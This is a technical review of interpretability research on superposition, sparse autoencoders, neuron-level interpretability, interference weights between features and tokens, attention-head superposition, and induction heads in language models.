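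A refinement from September 2026 relaxes the requirement that every combination must work. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers one fixed set of active features and chooses all the directions at random. The readout is then accurate with high probability if

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2n}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and the activations contain no noise. With a million features, ten active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,500 dimensions are enough. Doubling the number of active features only doubles this. Some combinations will still fail, and the directions in a trained network aren't random. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

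Because representation and access are distinct, a successful probe doesn't generally reveal the direction along which the network represents a feature. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product with "cat" is 1 and with "happy" is 0, but it doesn't point in the same direction as "cat". In Garg and colleagues' more extreme constructions, a feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its representation, and different features have nearly the same direction. These constructions require long vectors. If all representations and probes have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction.

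Storing features also takes much less width than computing them. Shi and colleagues report that if networks of width $m$, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, must be able to compute any given list of "and" combinations of input features, the list can contain at most about $m^2/\log m$ combinations. A network of the same width could store exponentially many features.

### Predicting loss from width

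In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived a numerical prediction from the theory and compared it with real language models. They studied the neural scaling law, the observation that loss falls in a regular way as models grow. They used a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights.

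With little superposition, the loss comes from features that the model has dropped. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$ at best. How fast it falls thus depends on the data. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference, which is proportional to the squared overlaps between directions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in $m$ dimensions they average $1/m$. The squared overlap between two random directions has the same average, hence the prediction

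$$L \propto \frac{1}{m}.$$

Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss. In toy models with 10,240 features and three quite different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The prediction fails when the frequencies fall steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

The researchers then measured four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. The squared overlaps between rows fell roughly as $1/m$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. For the loss on four text datasets, they fitted

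$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0,$$

with the same $C$ and $a$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a set of models from an earlier study of scaling.

Both values are close to 1, although neither error range includes it. An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width leaves 53% of the width-dependent loss, while an exponent of 1 would leave 50%. This is a reasonable match for such a simple theory, but several other explanations could account for it.

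Wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss should depend on depth, and assume that this part falls at a similar rate. The Chinchilla figure doesn't separate the effects of width and depth either, because it converts a known relation between loss and total parameters into one between loss and width. Training models of different widths but the same depth would be a cleaner test.

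Other theories predict the same relation. In one, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, and averaging over more parts reduces the error as $1/m$. Liu and colleagues argue that this explanation applies mainly to models with more capacity than the task requires. Their account of weak superposition would also give an exponent of 0.91 if feature frequencies fell as $1/i^{1.91}$. They rule this out because token frequencies fall roughly as $1/i$, but the frequencies of more abstract features are unknown.

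The measured overlaps are also weak evidence. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't avoid overlaps between its token vectors, and random vectors would show the same $1/m$ pattern. We can learn little from the measurements about features in the middle layers, which the theory is mainly meant to explain. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit does not identify the mechanism behind the scaling law, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

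## Do the neurons and features of real models fit the superposition theory?

To test the superposition theory inside a language model, researchers first have to find the model's features. From 2023 they mostly used sparse autoencoders because they assumed that individual neurons were too polysemantic to study. In 2026 several groups challenged that assumption, and with it part of the case for superposition.

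### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, it computes a list of feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

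Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, with length 1. The list $f$ is usually several times as long as $x$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The second term penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without it, the autoencoder could simply copy its input and reveal nothing.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows what an autoencoder is meant to do. The features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each of them changes the first coordinate when active, so that coordinate looks polysemantic. An autoencoder with three entries in its hidden layer can learn the three directions, so that a single active feature produces a single nonzero entry.

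*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. This looked like strong support for superposition, because an autoencoder built on that theory had turned hard-to-interpret neurons into a much larger number of clear features. The researchers thought the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". In May 2024 they published features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

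However, an autoencoder can find more features than dimensions even without superposition. Suppose a six-dimensional layer represents three colours and three shapes, all at right angles to each other, and every input has one colour and one shape. Describing an input by these six features takes two entries of strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An autoencoder with nine entries could instead learn a direction for each combination, such as "red circle". It could then reproduce the activation exactly with a single entry of strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours nine features over the six the layer uses, and all nine would make sense to a person.

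### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Autoencoders might also find interpretable features in any network that processes text, even one that has learned nothing. In 2025, researchers tested this by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features received about the same automated interpretability scores as those from trained transformers. The usual aggregate measures often did not show whether an autoencoder had captured anything the model had learned.

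One possible reason is that text already has the structure autoencoders are designed to find, since only a few of its many words and topics occur at any one point, and a random network largely preserves this structure. For example, random embeddings give 50,000 tokens almost perpendicular directions in a few hundred dimensions, so an autoencoder could find a clear feature for "Rome" in a network that has never trained on the word. Another possible reason is that random networks create or amplify this structure.

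This control weakens the case that good average scores reflect learned computation. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning. For example, random weights would be unlikely to produce a feature that responds to programming errors regardless of how the code is written. The control also isn't evidence against superposition, because the token directions in a random network overlap too. But the toy model makes the more specific prediction that training arranges features to limit interference, and finding many interpretable features doesn't show that this has happened.

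### Rings, curves and multipurpose directions

Some concepts take up more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a ring. In an idealised version, day $k$ has the vector

$$v_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday's direction overlaps with Tuesday's by 0.62, with Wednesday's by −0.22 and with Thursday's by −0.90. In the toy model, overlap between features increases the loss, so training tends to reduce it. In the ring, overlap is useful because it records which days are close together, and "two days later" is always the same rotation. A linear readout can still separate Monday from the other days with a threshold, because along Monday's direction Monday gives 1 and no other day gives more than 0.62. But a researcher whose autoencoder finds seven separate day features would miss the ring unless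 they also examined how the features' directions relate.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, describes how a model tracks the number of characters already in the current line, which it needs to do to write text with a fixed line width. The model represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. An autoencoder splits the curve into features that each respond to a certain range of counts.

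Anthropic researchers have argued that such cases matter little, since most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions. They consider it far more important that representations are mathematically linear, and wrote that otherwise "it's back to the drawing board". In 2024, Chris Olah described two parts of this linearity: the model combines features by adding their vectors, and it represents a stronger feature with a longer vector.

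Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges both parts with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. One length produces responses with negative sentiment, and the others produce unrelated behaviours. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

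These vectors came from a deliberate search, so ordinary text may never produce anything like them. Hewitt argues that vectors from autoencoders are no more natural, and asks anyone who relies on the distinction between natural and artificial vectors to define it. The experiments show that a model can respond to the same direction in several ways, but not how often this happens with the features it normally uses. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear.

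### Can researchers read neurons directly?

Polysemantic neurons were the main reason for turning to autoencoders. Anthropic's 2022 paper on toy models suggested that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features. But polysemanticity and superposition are different, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features are not in superposition. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and a layer of clean neurons is evidence against it only in that layer.

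Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features as building blocks for circuits in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where the model must choose between "like" and "likes". For each of four sentence types, they scored every component on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and checked that the model still preferred the right verb. Then they replaced the circuit itself and checked that the preference disappeared.

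Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where the output matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations one step earlier, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also switched to a scoring method that calculates gradients with the attention patterns, normalisation divisors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity frozen, much as the framework freezes attention. About 200 neurons then passed both tests almost perfectly, matching the autoencoder features. Because neurons are part of the model, using them also avoids the error that an autoencoder leaves, which researchers can't interpret.

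In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for the separate steps and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons. These results show that few neurons matter for a given task, but not that each neuron has only one function, because a neuron with five unrelated functions could belong to five small circuits.

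### An alternative explanation of polysemantic neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in the network that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

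Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The essay attributes the difficulty of interpreting the original neurons to problems with the architecture and to weak interpretability tools.

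The most useful test compared versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of space causes superposition, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts in each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence that image networks can respond to limited space by generalising, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle a much wider range of rare facts.

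Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models become polysemantic through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron takes on new inputs related to the ones it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each input is related to the one before it, even though the first and last look unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would group inputs largely because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere.

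In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be strongly positive or strongly negative in gated MLP layers. In 2023, an automated OpenAI study that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

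Cammarata warns that the new percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Splitting each neuron into two poles also makes single jobs more common, since a neuron that responds to two unrelated things with opposite signs counts as two poles with one job each. People are good at finding connections, so researchers would have to show that a neuron's inputs are more closely connected than randomly chosen ones before concluding that training grouped them for a reason.

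### Measuring what neurons do

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

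AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, since it takes little precision to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers put these predictions in place of the real values. Where the neuron fired strongly, this recovered 73% of the damage from ablating it, relative to the most that they could have recovered.
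- A model used the description to write text that would make the neuron fire. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The last two tests are much harder to pass with a vague description, and the second also checks that the description captures what matters to the rest of the model. Tigges and colleagues also included random directions as a baseline, which serves the same purpose as the random transformers did for autoencoders. If arbitrary mixtures of neurons were as easy to describe as single neurons, then single neurons would not be special.

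However, the results mainly concern strong activations. A feature spread across many neurons may appear only as a weak activation in each. The small rise in loss suggests that weak activations matter little on average, but the loss of a rare feature barely changes an average. If losing a feature adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats. The toy model predicts that rare features like this would overlap the most.

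Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it contributes the token "John".

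In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is evidence against the idea that the neurons behind a fact are an arbitrary set, though some of them could still be used for unrelated facts, as the "John" neuron is.

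### Objections from other models and other texts

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The question was how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of models without experts, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

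Even the largest Gemma model therefore needs a much bigger share of its neurons than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active for every token. Including it raises the share to about 18%, although a better way of choosing which neurons to keep lowers this to 12%. A complete explanation of one prediction by a large model would thus involve a great many neurons. But a long explanation can still consist of clear parts, so these numbers are stronger evidence against the claim that neurons are sparse than against the claim that they are interpretable.

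Much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. The neurons fired most strongly on only a few distinct tokens, as specialised neurons would, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

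*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to the Goodfire work, argues that the choice of texts is crucial. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text could do another on text that the researchers never tried. Researchers want explanations that hold in unexpected situations, so neurons should also make sense on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Olah raised the same concern about skip-trigrams.

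### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron represented only one feature, that would not remove the need for superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons across its 12 layers, and each writes a fixed vector to a residual stream with room for only 768 perpendicular directions, so these vectors have to overlap. The stream could avoid superposition only if the neurons represented no more than 768 distinct features in total.

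In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is much more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A network could correct the resulting errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if those layers computed in superposition.

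Anyone who holds this position has to explain how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. One answer is that the model stores facts in combinations of neurons. A fact about the Colosseum might involve one neuron for Italy, one for ancient buildings and one for tourism, each of which is also involved in other facts. A thousand neurons allow about 166 million different groups of three.

But if we count "the Colosseum" as a feature in its own right, its direction overlaps with those of many other landmarks, and there are again more features than neurons. The two accounts explain this overlap differently. If a model combines meaningful parts, the Colosseum and the Pantheon overlap because both are ancient buildings in Italy, and a researcher who knows what each neuron does can predict this. If a model uses superposition to save space, the Colosseum is likely to overlap with something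 it rarely occurs with, such as a programming error, and knowing the neurons' other uses does little to help a researcher predict the overlap.

The 2026 results favour meaningful combinations as the explanation for most strong activations of MLP neurons. If the results hold for rare features and unusual texts, they refute the claim that superposition makes neurons unreadable, which was the main reason for replacing neurons with autoencoder features. They leave the superposition theory largely intact for the residual stream. However, Turner, Wu and Batson still described neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026). They also point out that even a perfect set of features would not be enough to make a model's weights readable, because the features still have to communicate through the crowded residual stream. The virtual weights between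 two features can therefore be large even when the features never interact in practice.

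## Can circuits be read directly from a model's weights?

Researchers using the framework look for large entries in multiplied-out weight matrices. In 2021, tokens were the only units with a clear meaning that these matrices could connect. Features from an autoencoder or transcoder would allow the same approach in the middle of a model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah writes that a copying head's OV matrix, for example, should then connect each feature X to a feature that makes the model output X. Most of the large entries would lie on a diagonal. Elhage and colleagues measured positive eigenvalues, which were a way to detect this pattern without knowing the features.

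Superposition threatens this approach by adding large entries that serve no purpose.

### How superposition creates stray connections

Suppose one layer writes features along the directions $u_j$ and a later layer reads features along the directions $v_i$, all of length 1. Let $W^*_{ij}$ be the connection from feature $j$ to feature $i$ that the model would have if every feature had its own dimension. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* describes how these ideal connections fit into a narrower model:

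$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, v_i u_j^\top.$$

To read the connection from feature $l$ to feature $k$, a researcher multiplies by their directions:

$$v_k^\top W u_l = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\,(v_k \cdot v_i)(u_j \cdot u_l).$$

The term with $i = k$ and $j = l$ is the intended connection. Every other term is interference from a different connection, scaled by the overlap at both ends. Suppose the intended connection from "Python code" to the token "import" has strength 5. If "Python code" overlaps with "cooking" by 0.3, and "import" overlaps with "trombone" by 0.4, then the weights also contain a connection of 5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 from "cooking" to "trombone", which a researcher could mistake for an intended one.

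Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. The model does compute with them, but they don't help it predict. They may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail.

Olah and colleagues demonstrated the effect by treating the toy model of superposition as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself. In the triangle of three features, the three weights of 1 do the copying and the six weights of −0.5 are interference. They then trained models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The distribution of weights resembled the one *Towards Monosemanticity* reported for a Hebrew feature in a one-layer language model. In two models trained from different random starts, the copying weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those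 in the other.

Some interference weights appear too large to ignore. In the language model, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had useful and apparently useless weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this in a second toy model, which squeezes 128 features into 16 dimensions and needs only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections. They chose the settings of both toy models to match the earlier plots, so the resemblance shows that superposition can produce such patterns, but not that it did so in the language model. They describe their confidence as low.

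### What counts as interference?

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first compares the model's weights with ideal ones, which a researcher would get by giving every pair of features its own weight and training those weights directly. Any difference between the two sets counts as interference. Under the second definition, a weight is interference if ablating it does not raise the loss.

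Comparing a weight with its ideal value and ablating it can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and compression has shrunk it to 0.8, the comparison gives an interference of −0.2. The whole weight is real by the ablation test, because removing it would raise the loss.

Applying either definition to a large model takes a great deal of computation. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections between them. Anthropic's researchers turned to graphs that explain one prompt at a time mainly to avoid this problem.

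### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues applied the ablation definition to a language model small enough to measure directly. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one layer of four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has no biases or layer normalisation, so every path is an exact product of matrices.

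The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back, so that the output stayed exactly the same. They then multiplied out every path. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which gives six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 21 million |
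| Feature to logit | 17 million |
| Input to logit, through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Input to feature, through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Input to input, for the attention scores of four heads | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model. The original weights can't set all these connections independently, because every path has to pass through the 256-dimensional stream.

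### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to a logit, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $s$ is how strongly the source is active, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the target token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. Suppose the source is a token that is present, so $s = 1$. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045 nats, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08. The smaller weight is almost 180 times as effective, because adding to the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes the prediction.

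Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight. For weights that lead to a logit, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the target token really comes next and 0 otherwise. With $w = 1$, $s = 1$ and $p = 0.2$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when another token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when the target does. The weight is therefore helpful if the target comes next more than 13.5% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of each weight in their samples.

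### From "IN" to "utions"

The training data include paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But "E" is not the top token for any single path. The direct path from the current token and its position raises " Mrs" most, the attention path raises "ely" most, and the MLP path raises "ATION" most. The model predicts "E" because all three paths raise it fairly strongly.

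The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero, and the first is negative for any positive weight, so this weight can only do harm. The harm is small because other paths keep "utions" improbable. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible endings in capitals.

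This is good evidence that large weights in a trained transformer can be pure interference. The evidence doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. Turner and colleagues attribute the large weight to the narrow residual stream, since training wouldn't make this weight large if it could set it independently. However, the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

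Large weights can be informative or misleading. A feature for Chinese text has helpful large weights to fragments of Chinese characters, which are its largest. But a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting weights by effectiveness moves those to Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights still rank among the most effective.

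A third feature is active on newlines in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, but the two contributions nearly cancel, so neither explains when the feature is active. Attention to earlier code pushes the feature toward activating on both newlines and other whitespace, but negative direct weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it inactive there. Sorting by effectiveness revealed these negative weights.

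### How many weights does the model need?

Effectiveness does identify a large number of weights that barely matter. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats for the full model:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

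Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But even removing 85% left 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Keeping only 1%, about as many as the original has, made the predictions much worse.

They also estimated how many weights are helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and about 13% had no effect. Many of the positive values are tiny, but tens of percent of the sample remained after the researchers excluded weights whose effect might be zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights hold 90% of the total helpfulness, and the top 13.6% hold 99%. The 2.43% would still be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model. Finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, and the estimate assumes that the effects of removing individual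 weights can be added together.

Counting helpful weights may also overstate how many belong to useful circuits. Suppose the direct path adds 3 to the logit of "utions" after "IN", and an attention path subtracts 3. Removing the attention weight would make "utions" about 20 times as likely relative to every other token, so that weight counts as helpful. But it only corrects interference, and a model with enough capacity would need neither weight. Comparing the weights with ideal ones would reveal this, but ablating them one at a time does not.

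### A better filter or a better basis?

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring weights would produce a much smaller model. By helpfulness, the most direct measure of a single weight's value, tens of percent of the weights appear useful. They recommend looking for a better basis, meaning the set of units between which connections are measured.

For example, suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. Expressing this rule as connections between individual tokens takes a million weights. All of them may be helpful, so no filter should remove them. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the same rule takes about 2,000 connections. The units that Turner and colleagues used could clearly be improved, since several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too.

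Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Matryoshka Attribution* that better filters would help. They rebuilt the toy model with 128 features and learned a score for each weight by repeatedly keeping only the highest-scoring weights and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. Unlike removing weights one at a time, this accounts for how they work together. The learned scores identified the real connections much better than the simple measures Olah and colleagues tried. Removing some of the interference weights even reduced the loss below that of the intact model. But the toy model has the right features by construction and only a few real connections to find. The language model may not have such a small set of connections between tokens and transcoder features.

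The weight subcomponents that Goodfire's method produces are one candidate for a better basis. Shi and colleagues report that the latest version found about 6,500 to 7,000 active subcomponents in a four-layer language model, and this number hardly changed when the researchers allowed more. However, an adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal drastically changed the output. Nobody has tested whether the method can separate useful circuits from a known amount of interference. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between subcomponents of different layers.

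Like the formula for stray connections, the method also assumes that a model's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Olah and colleagues give an example where this assumption seems to fail. Two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the model has to double each. The formula adds a weight of 2 for each feature, for a total of 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both. One could call this shared weight a single mechanism, but that description becomes less natural when features share only part of their weights.

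Another approach is to train models with very few weights from the start, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

### Superposition among attention heads

The framework's other basic unit is the attention head. If a model can spread one behaviour over several heads, the QK and OV circuits of a single head could be as misleading as a single virtual weight.

In May 2023, Anthropic's researchers thought they had produced this in a toy model. They trained small one-layer transformers on sets of patterns that a single head can't separate, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". With more such patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* corrected this interpretation, because two heads can learn many such patterns without any error:

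1. One head attends to the current token and raises the right word as if "keep" had appeared: "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at".
2. The other head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output.

This is an exact algorithm that uses competition for attention, like Shlegeris's counterexample to skip-trigrams, so the researchers were no longer certain that their example involved superposition.

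A later toy model from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) came closer to the original theory. The researchers generated five artificial attention heads and trained a model to imitate them with only two. The model arranged the five in a regular geometric pattern, much as the toy model of superposition arranges features, but only when each head's OV matrix was mostly zeros.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition among attention heads in an 18-layer language model. They trained a variant of the transcoder, with 100,000 features, to imitate an attention layer. Each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition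 among heads. However, features that can combine heads have more freedom to fit the data, so they could do better even if the model did not spread its own features across heads.

A head can also have several unrelated functions without any superposition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had studied for its part in measuring line width. It also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. A head can keep its functions separate because it writes to many dimensions. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell the neuron's meanings apart. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this head keeps its functions separate. They suspect that some behaviours span several heads, but have no confirmed example in a real language model.

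## Do attention-head circuits found in small models appear in large ones?

Finding a circuit shows what training produced in one particular model. A larger model could share any of three things with that model: the algorithm it uses for a behaviour, the types of component it contains (such as previous-token heads and induction heads), and the wiring, with matching heads at similar depths that pass information to each other in the same way.

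### Induction heads

The framework's clearest prediction about larger models is that they contain induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for these heads in 34 models, from one-layer attention-only models to a full language model with 13 billion parameters. They could not work out the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. Their wiring can differ, though. The researchers saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use Q-composition, while those in the framework's models rely mainly on K-composition.

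"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes the hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. It measures in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which shows how much a model gains from the extra context. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared during the same period.

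In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence. The researchers also changed the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a single layer the information that normally comes from a previous-token head. One-layer models otherwise show little in-context learning, but they developed it with this change.

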